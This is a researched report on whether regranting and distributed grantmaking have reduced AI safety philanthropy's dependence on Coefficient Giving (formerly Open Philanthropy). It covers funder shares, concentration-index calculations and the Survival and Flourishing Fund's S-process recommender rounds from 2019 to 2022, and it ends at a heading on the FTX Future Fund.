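# Regranting and distributed grantmaking in AI safety: have they reduced dependence on one funder?

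## How concentrated AI safety funding is, and how to tell

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund part of it in-house, and governments fund another part through research agencies and public institutes. The rest (independent labs, think tanks, training programs and individual researchers on short stipends) depends on philanthropy. Most of that philanthropy has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

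A field is a funder monoculture when one funder, or a few who think alike, decide where most of the money goes. Since 2019, several programs have tried to spread these decisions more widely. In regranting, a donor gives several people, called regrantors, their own budgets, and each decides which projects to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has mainly distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses recommenders who evaluate applications, and the donor chooses how far to defer to them. Judging whether such programs reduced the field's dependence on one funder requires knowing how large that dependence was and which kind of dependence is at issue.

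### Who pays

AI safety has few philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds itself. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 for time-sensitive grants. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, mostly find their own grantees. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic work. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the newcomer. It is debatable whether its money comes from outside the AI companies.

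### How large the share is

The best early count is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), updated in January 2025. He added up the grant databases of the main funds and counted only work on risks from advanced AI, leaving out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. For 2023 he put Open Philanthropy at about $46 million, SFF at about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mostly to individuals, at about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy therefore gave about 57% of the three funds' total. These figures don't include smaller funds, academic grants or most individual donors. They also don't include company spending, which he estimated separately at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

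A funder's share in these counts can jump from year to year because a foundation that promises five years of support records the whole sum at once, as Open Philanthropy did with $11 million for a Berkeley research center in 2021. Money in hand is also different from money granted. McAleese left out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, received in 2021. That gift was about twice the $336 million he counted for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants over its whole history.

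At the end of 2024, Benjamin Todd, who had just served as an SFF recommender, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. He gave no calculation. He also wrote that Good Ventures often provides 80% of a grantee's funding, which may matter more to the grantees.

One comparison suggests a lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies an AI safety total of $450–750 million. The foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its own 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, or 22–37% of that total. This is weak evidence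 against Todd's "more than half", because the ratio is a round number that mixes two years and the $168 million may leave out policy work.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest count for 2025 and 2026. Manifund, a funding platform with a small regranting program, revises the list often, so the table uses its figures as of November 1, 2026. The shares are calculated from those figures.

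| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| SFF | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons (first round in 2026) | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2% |
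| AISTOF | $15M | 3% | $40M | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
| Four smaller funds, Manifund among them | $7M | 1% | $33M | 2% |

About 70% is a fair summary of Coefficient Giving's 2025 share, which holds up fairly well under different definitions. Manifund's $409 million combines Coefficient Giving's AI fund ($324.3 million) with its fund for global catastrophic risks generally ($85.0 million). The share is 67% with the AI fund alone, and 69% with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reports for 2025. The other funders' rows also include money for other causes. A forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, puts only about 86% of SFF's money that year in AI, and Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funds, and AISTOF makes some grants through Manifund.

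The 54% for 2026 is much less certain because it rests on what funders plan to spend. As of November 1, the OpenAI Foundation had not published the list of AI grants it described in June as nearly final. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share is 62%, so nearly half of the apparent fall depends on including the foundation. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave a much higher figure for Longview by doubling a half-year rise in a running total on its website. The compiler also wrote that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

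If the other funders spend what they plan, their combined giving will rise from $157 million to $852 million in a year. That would be a substantial increase in funding from outside the dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, even though it is also more than doubling its own giving.

### What the main donor stopped funding, and the new name

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, and it began funding AI safety in 2015. It has always been a separate organization with its own staff, but for most of its life Good Ventures has been its main client. The difference between adviser and donor became visible in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few "sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one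 focus area.

The announcement did not list the areas affected. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy's forum post on the decision, named the ones they knew of: wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds and gene editing. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to take up research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, but now could not.

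Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the same thread that the change looked more like a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions than a shorter list of priorities. He wrote that Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety yet had apparently become ineligible. Moskovitz did not really dispute this. He answered that he could not know every grantee or separate himself from responsibility for them, that attention, energy, stress and political influence were now scarcer for him than money, and that he had preferred to forgo some value. He also wrote that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. That remark is the most informative in the thread about who decides, because a team of professional grantmakers had assessed these areas and wanted to fund some of them, and the donor's view prevailed.

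Todd, who read the resulting applications as a recommender in that SFF round, estimated that organizations in the dropped categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the round. He also listed gaps with other causes. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem under American influence, foundations cannot give to political campaigns, and Open Philanthropy had judged most agent foundations work (theoretical research on how idealized agents reason and choose) to be below its bar.

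Good Ventures has since reversed part of this. On October 1, 2025, an update under *An update from Good Ventures* reported that it would again consider digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. The update described the change as less significant because Open Philanthropy could by then send such proposals to other donors.

The organization changed its name because of those other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained on November 18, 2025, that it wanted to advise many philanthropists and had turned its program areas into funds that any large donor could join. Donors other than Good Ventures had supplied over $100 million across all causes in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. With more donors, the grants depend less on any one person's willingness to keep giving. But Coefficient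 Giving still decides which grants its funds make, no matter how many donors contribute to them.

### The argument over a dominant funder

Hardly anyone defends concentration for its own sake, and the dominant funder doesn't either. In 2024 Open Philanthropy called the reliance on one donor "a structural risk". In 2025 the same organization, now called Coefficient Giving, said it had been slow to see that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research, and that it was glad AISTOF had funded some of that work in the meantime. That admission is better evidence than most of what critics offer, because the organization had no reason to invent it.

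*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Jack Lewars, 2026) makes the fullest case against a single large funder. Lewars, who advises major donors, compares the field to a monopsony, a market with one buyer. He considers funding too concentrated if no one else could become a grantee's majority funder after the main one left, which is the case for many grantees. One program officer's uncertain judgment can therefore decide whether an organization survives, and organizations plan around that judgment. Lewars reports sitting in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He adds that a scandal or financial loss at one institution would hurt the whole field, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation did on a smaller scale in 2022, and that no single team is suited to judging both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million ones. Lewars declares a conflict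 of interest, since he runs his own fund and earns his living from advice on such choices.

The self-censorship claim is the hardest to check because applicants who trim their plans leave no record of it. Lewars offers an anecdote. Moskovitz went a little further in 2024, conceding to Habryka in an exchange about how people at Open Philanthropy felt that his decisions had had a chilling effect he had not intended. His statement concerns staff, not applicants, and doesn't show how many projects changed. Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF and the later Lightspeed Grants, both of which he saw as ways to diversify funding. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was already paying for these, so Open Philanthropy's money would have made them less independent. Habryka answered that he had asked for development and operating costs,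 and that Lightspeed aimed to bring in more donors.

The best argument on the other side is that experienced grantmakers know things outsiders don't. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that money was plentiful but people able to investigate grants were scarce. His staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, seen the results, and heard things in confidence that outsiders have not. They also do what he calls active grantmaking, which means identifying a missing organization, looking for a founder and helping to set it up. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications, which, as far as he knew, was nearly all SFF did.

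A past SFF recommender, addressed in the thread as Scott, told Muehlhauser that SFF hires people for a month or two and they move millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. Scott argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same and has no bottleneck, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can have a funding gap for ordinary reasons: it wants other funders, it is waiting in a queue, its uses for more money fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or its needs grew after the last grant. But he also wrote that in some cases he knew of specific information that made him pessimistic about an SFF grantee, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time would have chosen differently.

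If that is right, it is a drawback of using part-time deciders, but it is less clearly an argument for having one big funder. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving could tell SFF which applications fell into which category. This would close only part of the gap, because program officers presumably cannot pass on some of what they learn in confidence. Experience also doesn't prevent large mistakes. A further commenter cited the foundation's early grant to OpenAI, which looked bad to them in hindsight.

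Having several funders who can each act alone also creates the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project needs to convince only the most optimistic of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a certain harmful project for a good one, and that funders err independently. With one funder, the project has a 5% chance of being funded. With twelve, the chance that at least one backs it is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. More funders also help good projects that most reviewers would miss: if each funder has a 20% chance of seeing the merit, the chance that at least one of twelve does is about 93%. Whether more funders are better therefore depends on how often a grant in this field does damage, compared with how often a worthwhile project fails to find a backer. Lewars takes the curse seriously and concludes that the field needs a handful of large funders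 who compare notes, probably fewer than fifteen.

A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* favored more funders but thought decentralization would make the movement lose its ability to limit support for projects that embarrass everyone, and gave FTX's fast grants as the example. A dominant funder has a reputation to lose and someone accountable for each grant. But Moskovitz felt answerable for everything, so he funded less, and he came to hope that other donors would take up the subjects he had dropped, along with their non-financial burdens.

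### Four questions and one number

People who say that funding has "diversified" can mean at least four things: the money comes from more donors, more people decide where it goes, different people and organizations receive it, or it pays for different work. Regranting mainly changes who decides, and any of the four can change without the others.

Manifund reports that Tallinn funded $34.10 million of SFF's main round in 2026 and Moskovitz funded $29.03 million. So Coefficient Giving's main donor supplied 46% of the money in the best-known alternative to it, though outsiders made the recommendations. Money and decisions are also separate at the Long-Term Future Fund, which got about 40% of its funding from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to McAleese's figures. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, holds a $25.6 million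 grant from Coefficient Giving.

New grantmakers may also pick familiar grantees. Muehlhauser noted that many organizations in SFF's latest batch had already received Coefficient Giving grants. A second source of money can still matter to a grantee that wants one. Coefficient Giving observed that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single funder, so a dollar from elsewhere can bring in roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. In such cases, outside money makes the grantee less dependent on the dominant funder but leaves that funder's share of the field about the same. It also doesn't show that the field is funding people or ideas it would otherwise have missed, which depends on what would have happened to the projects without the grants.

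For money and for decisions there is a simple measure. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of total funding. It equals 1 when a single funder pays for everything and $1/n$ when $n$ funders pay equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, which is how many equal funders would produce the same index. In a hypothetical field with four funders whose shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the index is $0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42$, and the effective number of funders is about 2.4.

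If the 20% funder hands its decisions to twelve regrantors with equal budgets, the concentration of money stays the same, but the concentration of decisions falls. The funder's contribution to the decision index drops from $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to $12 \times (0.2/12)^2 = 0.0033$, which lowers the index to 0.383 and raises the effective number of deciders to 2.6. Even a thousand regrantors could not raise that number past 2.63, because the other three funders still contribute 0.38 to the index. Splitting the 60% funder into just two independent halves, which is roughly Lewars's thought experiment, has a much larger effect, lowering the index to 0.24 and raising the effective number to 4.2. If the 60% funder instead gave equal budgets to twelve independent deciders, the effective number would be 11.1.

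The same calculation on Manifund's rows gives an index of 0.54 for 2025, or 1.8 effective funders, and 0.33 for 2026, or 3.0 effective funders. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 index is 0.42, or 2.4 effective funders, which coincidentally matches the invented field. Splitting SFF's 2026 money equally among its twelve recommenders raises the effective number of funders from 3.03 to 3.04.

The measured concentration depends heavily on who counts as one decider, which is a judgment. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and 43 of its grantmaking staff work on AI-focused teams. If each of them counted as an independent decider with an equal budget, the 2026 number would rise from 3 to about 22. They should not be counted this way, because when Good Ventures dropped a subject in 2024, the decision bound every program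 officer on the same day. Regrantors and recommenders need the same scrutiny, since twelve people who read the same forums and know the same founders may make fewer than twelve independent decisions. The index uses only budgets, so it cannot measure this.

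## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommender process, 2019–2022

SFF was the earliest program to hand one donor's budget to several people. It opened in 2019, and the forum post *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until* (2019) suggests that it took over much of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research on risks to human survival. Only charities could receive SFF's money, so a project without charity status had to find a charity to host it. The fund's stated goal was the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity, which covers more than AI, and by the end of 2022 it had also supported work on nuclear winter, voting reform and charter cities.

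### Seven rounds and one main donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran seven rounds between late 2019 and the end of 2022. The expected and final totals below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Each donor's total is the sum of the grants SFF listed under that donor's name.

| Round | Expected | Announced total | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | $1–2M | $2.01M | Tallinn $1.09M, SFF's own money $0.92M |
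| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5M | $1.82M | Tallinn $0.92M, SFF $0.65M, McCaleb $0.25M |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3M | $3.63M | Tallinn $2.71M, SFF $0.65M, McCaleb $0.25M |
| 2021, first half | $9–10M | $9.76M | Tallinn $9.51M, McCaleb $0.24M |
| 2021, second half | $8–12M | $9.61M | Tallinn $8.86M, Casey and Family Foundation $0.50M, McCaleb $0.25M |
| 2022, first half | $5–10M | $8.06M | Tallinn |
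| 2022, second half | about $8M | $10M | Tallinn |

The totals add up to $44.9 million, though they are slightly uncertain. The grants listed for the first half of 2022 come to $8.6 million, probably because SFF adds grants to its lists after the announcement. Tallinn supplied about 92% of the money, or 1.2 effective donors on the concentration index. The other early individual donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, gave only about $1 million across four rounds. SFF gave AI safety a second large source of money alongside Open Philanthropy, but any independence within SFF had to come from the recommenders.

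### From opinions to grants

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, developed SFF's method with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation. Participants enter their opinions as numbers into a program (a spreadsheet until 2020, an app since), which calculates the grants that would result. They can then see how the grants would change if someone changed their mind or if a donor trusted one recommender more than another.

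The most detailed description comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was a recommender in the second half of 2021 and published a long account of the round. Combined with SFF's own announcements, it gives this sequence:

1. Tallinn, with some input from the other donors, invites candidates and picks the final group, usually six people. He wants a variety of views and a mix of new and returning members, and he leaves part of the choice to chance.
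2. Organizations apply. The recommenders look through the list and declare conflicts of interest, and the group votes on each one. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but may not otherwise join the discussion or give it money.
3. Each recommender enters a marginal utility function for each applicant, which states how much good each further dollar would do.
4. The program simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the program gives $1,000 of that recommender's budget to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. This continues until the budgets run out.
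5. The recommenders meet several times, argue about the applicants and revise their functions. The program points out where they disagree most. They pick topics by approval voting, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later described it: each person marks every topic they would like to discuss, and the topics with the most marks come first. The functions lock at the end of the last meeting.
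6. Each donor enters a similar function for each recommender, stating how much good the donor expects from further dollars under that person's direction. These functions set the recommenders' budgets.
7. The donors make final adjustments and pay the grants.

In 2021 a recommender described each function with three settings: the value $v$ of the first dollar, the amount $m$ beyond which more money would do no good, and the curvature of the line between them. With the default straight line, the value of the next dollar after an applicant has received $x$ dollars is

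$$u(x) = v\left(1 - \frac{x}{m}\right), \qquad 0 \le x \le m.$$

A dollar given to an applicant that could use $1 million is therefore worth half as much once the applicant has $500,000. Money from any recommender counts toward $x$. If a colleague has already funded a recommender's favorite applicant, the next dollar there is worth less, and the program moves that recommender's budget to their next choice. Recommenders can also give money to an imaginary applicant called "hold", which returns it to the donors for later rounds.

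Donors gave some recommenders more influence than others. In Mowshowitz's round, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential, or about three times as much if money sent to "hold" is counted. The difference has little effect on concentration. With six evenly spaced budgets, the largest twice the smallest, the effective number of deciders is still 5.7.

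The S-process is not full delegation because donors make the final decisions. They may change the amounts, make grants that nobody recommended, and talk to recommenders outside the meetings as much as they like. SFF said in every announcement that its donors were not bound by the result. The announcements do not show how often Tallinn overrode a recommendation, so outsiders know who took part but not how much the recommendations affected the final grants.

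### One enthusiast against a mild consensus

SFF designed the process to favor applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over applicants that everyone finds acceptable. In a simplified example, three recommenders, A, B and C, control $100,000 each, and six applicants want $100,000 each. Each recommender gives each applicant one score, and an applicant receives the full amount or nothing.

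| Applicant | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| V | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Given the same opinions and money, a committee that averages its scores funds X, Y and Z, while three people with separate budgets fund U, V and W.

Which list is better depends mostly on why the recommenders gave zeros. If B and C examined U carefully and found no value in it, A is probably wrong, and the average is the better guide. If they never looked, A's 9 is the only information anyone has about U. Suppose X, Y and Z are worth their scores, 13 in total, and each enthusiast is right with probability $p$, while a mistaken grant does nothing. U, V and W are then worth $27p$ together, so separate budgets do better if enthusiasts are right more than 48% of the time. If a mistaken grant does as much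 harm as a good one does good, the total is $54p - 27$, and enthusiasts must be right more than 74% of the time, so the unilateralist's curse can also arise within one fund.

By Mowshowitz's account, many of the zeros in a real round would have been uninformed. Usually one person investigated an applicant for a few hours, and many applicants got no investigation. Uninformed zeros are a reason for separate budgets. But he also wrote that recommenders relied heavily on their existing impressions and on others' past decisions, so some of the 9s would have been uninformed too.

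Separate budgets also avoid the need to compare different recommenders' values, which Mowshowitz pointed out have no clear relation to one another. Under averaging, A could get U a grant by doubling all their scores, which would raise U's average to 6, above the 5.3 of Y and Z. With separate budgets, the doubling changes nothing because the program compares A's scores only with each other.

The contrast is smaller with the real functions. Suppose the scores in the table are first-dollar values, every applicant has $m$ = $100,000, and the lines are straight. Turn-taking then gives U, V and W about $68,000 each, X about $42,000, and Y and Z about $27,000 each. Averaging the scores would give U, V and W about $41,000 each, X about $65,000, and Y and Z about $56,000 each. So the S-process shifts money toward applicants with one strong supporter but still funds those everybody mildly likes.

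Recommenders had separate budgets, and several often wanted to fund the same applicant. Whoever ranked it highest paid for it and had less left for their own second choice, so a strategic recommender would understate their interest and let a colleague pay. Mowshowitz wrote that there were plenty of such opportunities, that he tried not to use them, and that he believed the others did the same. He proposed that the group first fund whatever most members would have funded alone, so that nobody had to hide their interest.

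### Objecting in public

Because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a grant recommended, the others need some way to object, and SFF changed the rules for this several times. In the first round, each recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2019). A donor could still make the grant, but it would not appear on the round's public list. The recommenders in the next round voted unanimously to drop the veto (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020), but the veto returned in the second half of 2020 and was still in force in the first half of 2021.

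Mowshowitz's group dropped the veto again. He explained that a recommender who had a veto and did not use it would seem to approve of every grant on the list. He would have felt obliged to veto the $485,000 grant to the AI Objectives Institute, whose agenda he thought harmful. Without a veto, he could stop the grant only by persuasion. He also wrote that he believed the group would have used an "ultimatum" if one particular organization had been about to receive money, but that did not happen.

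In 2022 SFF adopted a compromise in which a grant stays on the list, but each recommender who wants to disown it publicly adds an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed one such grant in the first half of that year, $100,000 to the Earth Law Center, and there were none in the second half. This could mean that recommenders rarely thought a grant harmful, or that they disliked disowning one in public.

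The asterisk does not affect funding, so it only partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint. The functions cannot go below zero, so the program treats an applicant that a recommender considers useless the same as one they consider dangerous. He suggested allowing negative values that everyone could see, with each recommender deciding how much weight to give a colleague's negative values.

The early announcements, covering the first round, the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021, may also leave out grants that a donor made after a veto. SFF promised to publish all grants from its own money elsewhere on its site, but that promise did not cover grants from Tallinn or McCaleb.

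### What Mowshowitz saw in 2021

Mowshowitz's round paid out $9.6 million. It took four meetings of several hours each, plus many more hours of reading, research and calls with applicants. He wrote that this felt like a lot of time but far less than the sum deserved, and that some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. He praised the other recommenders for taking the work seriously and cooperating, but was frustrated that he could not get his deeper worries across to most of them.

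Those worries were about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and the source of much of AI safety's philanthropy. Mowshowitz is not an effective altruist and SFF has no formal tie to the movement, but he thought the movement's reputations, relationships and ways of thinking had largely captured the round.

He explained this by listing ways to get money, and stressed that these were what the process rewarded, not what he wanted it to reward. An applicant should start by applying, because organizations applied too rarely. It should ask for a lot and make a credible case that it could spend it. It should have a clear story of impact that fitted a cause the recommenders already recognized. It should look competent, avoid visible risks and uncomfortable associations, and not be caught lying. It should also know insiders, but not be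 so close to a recommender that the recommender had to step aside.

His claim about large requests follows from the arithmetic. A recommender's budget runs out when the next dollar is worth the same everywhere. If that common value is $\lambda$, an applicant receives

$$x = m\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{v}\right).$$

The share of its needs that an applicant gets depends on its quality $v$, but the sum also grows in proportion to $m$, the amount it could use. If a recommender has $550,000 and two equally good applicants, one able to use $100,000 and the other $1 million, the small one gets $50,000 and the large one $500,000. To give an applicant the $200,000 it needed, a recommender had to bend the curve sharply or claim that the applicant could use perhaps $400,000. The recommender estimates $m$, but the applicant's request anchors the estimate. Mowshowitz regretted not giving more to the Topos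 Institute, a mathematics research group that received $450,000 in total, and he blamed the default curves and the institute's reasonable request.

SFF published grants but not requests, so outsiders can't test this directly. The Long-Term Future Fund, however, disclosed its request. *Long-Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) mentions an application to SFF for $1–1.5 million, and the fund got $675,000 in the first half of 2021. Straight lines tend to produce partial awards of this size, but one case is very little evidence.

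According to Mowshowitz, insiders had three advantages. They knew that SFF existed and what it wanted. Recommenders with little time relied on what they or their friends knew about applicants. Recommenders were also more comfortable with applicants who had familiar labels, because they trusted them not to embarrass everyone. But he thought being an insider could also cost an applicant money. He had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure because he knew its staff and wrote regularly on its forum, LessWrong, and he believed this cost Lightcone a good deal. Lightcone still received $880,000 from the round, which shows that one abstention matters little when any other recommender can support the applicant.

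He wrote that most of the money went to organizations with explicit effective altruist branding in their application titles, and he counted Lightcone among them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the charity that received each grant. Grants paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Effective Altruism Foundation total $4.81 million, almost exactly half, and adding Lightcone brings the share to 59%. These figures support his count but probably overstate the bias he inferred from it, because some of the grantees were research groups, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, that used the movement's charity as the legal host SFF required.

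Surprisingly, the group had too much money, by his account. He wrote that any one recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it, and that the group came close to spending it all only by pooling their choices. An applicant mostly had to convince someone that funding it was better than nothing. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), a forum post advertising the same round, also mentioned a relatively high acceptance rate.

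This limits what we can learn from the round about separate budgets. With $600,000, the three recommenders in the example would fund all six applicants, and so would a committee that averaged. The two methods differ most when money is short, and in 2021 it wasn't. The remaining differences came from who applied and which applicants at least one person liked.

A recommender could also influence who applied. When Mowshowitz realized he could invite applicants, he brought in Emergent Ventures India, a program that makes small grants to talented people and for which he trusted the economist Tyler Cowen's judgment. It received $115,000. Mowshowitz noted that its staff were outside the effective altruist circle and did not use the movement's vocabulary. This is the clearest case in his account of an outside recommender getting money to a grantee that probably would not otherwise have been in the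 round, though the program had little to do with AI safety.

Mowshowitz was one of six recommenders. He stated his strong disagreements at the start and admitted he was not confident that he had marked every opinion as an opinion. His account is most reliable on the program's settings and the order of events. His explanations of other people's motives are much harder to check. Two other recommenders from the round, Habryka and Beth Barnes, let SFF publish their names, and the other three stayed anonymous.

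### Replies and later changes

The most substantial reply came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war and had received $979,000. Some recommenders had worried about ALLFED's honesty because it had averaged experts' estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war and applied that same average to future years. Each year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates, so the average should fall over time. ALLFED had not changed the number after someone pointed this out. Mowshowitz thought this deserved only a moderate penalty, since funders had pushed everyone to produce impressive figures and his own calculation still favored the grant.

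In the comments, ALLFED at first disputed that it had made a mistake, arguing that the study it relied on already accounted for the absence of accidental launches, so a further correction would count the same evidence twice. After its founder, David Denkenberger, spent several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz, ALLFED lowered its estimate, and Mowshowitz said he was satisfied. The exchange took place in public after the grant because the recommenders had not had time to settle the question during the round.

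Other commenters objected to the tone. One wrote that words like "horrifying" push readers toward a harsher verdict than the argument supports, especially about a group that Mowshowitz himself called unusually good. He replied that an exceptional institution can still get something badly wrong, and that he had wanted to report what he saw and let readers judge. Another commenter agreed with his suggestion that paid assistants should investigate every applicant for recommenders in advance, and had hoped for some time that volunteer grantmakers would try this. When a student who ran a college effective altruism group asked which deep problems he meant, Mowshowitz declined to go further in an already long post, so his central charge remained mostly unsupported.

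Recommenders' lack of time, which Muehlhauser also pointed to in 2026, is hard to fix when they work part-time. Mowshowitz doubted that he could have doubled his hours at any reasonable price.

SFF changed its procedures in the following years, though it is unclear how much Mowshowitz's post contributed. According to him, the developers already planned to let recommenders draw any curve that never rises, which would remove much of the distortion in favor of large requests. By the first half of 2022, SFF had added Speculation Grants, quick grants that trusted individuals make before the round ends. For the second half, SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a limit of $200,000 for each of these individuals who approved a request.

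SFF deducts a Speculation Grant from the amount later recommended in the round. The Language Model Safety Fund got $340,000 early and a recommendation of $582,000, so it received $582,000 in total. If the early grant is larger, the grantee keeps it and gets nothing more. The Foresight Institute kept $80,000 although the recommenders had suggested only $15,000. In the first half of 2022, the early grant was larger in five of nine cases. All five were small, but they show that the two groups of deciders valued the same applicants quite differently. Unlike the original process, Speculation Grants also help applicants who can't wait months for an answer.

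By 2024 the group of recommenders had grown from six to twelve, and SFF had divided it into three tracks. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz as a recommender in one of them. In later rounds, a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" also gave some weight to the group's average opinion alongside individual opinions.

### How separate the recommenders were

Giving six people separate budgets produces six independent decisions only if they judge independently. The first five rounds, through 2021, had 30 recommender seats. The recommenders in 18 of them let SFF publish their names, and they were only 11 different people. Habryka, who helped design the process, served in all five rounds. McCaleb was both a donor and a recommender in the first half of 2020. The recommenders in the other 12 seats stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of them served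 repeatedly or compare their names with the list of grantees.

Habryka's own projects, LessWrong and Lightcone, received $2.37 million in three of these rounds, about 9% of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $898,000 for the work of Critch, another of the S-process's designers, at a Berkeley research center. Critch was not among the four recommenders SFF named for that round. If the earlier rounds followed the rule Mowshowitz described, Habryka could not have given money to his own organization, so other recommenders must have supported it. The grants suggest that recommenders and grantees often came from the same circle, but they are not evidence of self-dealing, and a small field will always have such overlaps.

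The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar connection to SFF, since Habryka was one of the fund's managers while he was an SFF recommender. SFF gave the fund $675,000 in the first half of 2021 and $1.417 million in the second. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues 2021) reported the first of these grants as an addition to the fund's budget, along with 18 new grants worth $982,469. In the second half of 2021, SFF also gave $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes small grants too, so 22% of that round went to people who would choose the final recipients themselves. Mowshowitz disliked this layering in general, but he acknowledged that such funds can make small grants to individuals whom SFF's recommenders had no time to assess. The layering put more people between Tallinn's money and its final use, but at least one of them had also taken part in SFF's allocation.

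## The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, 2022

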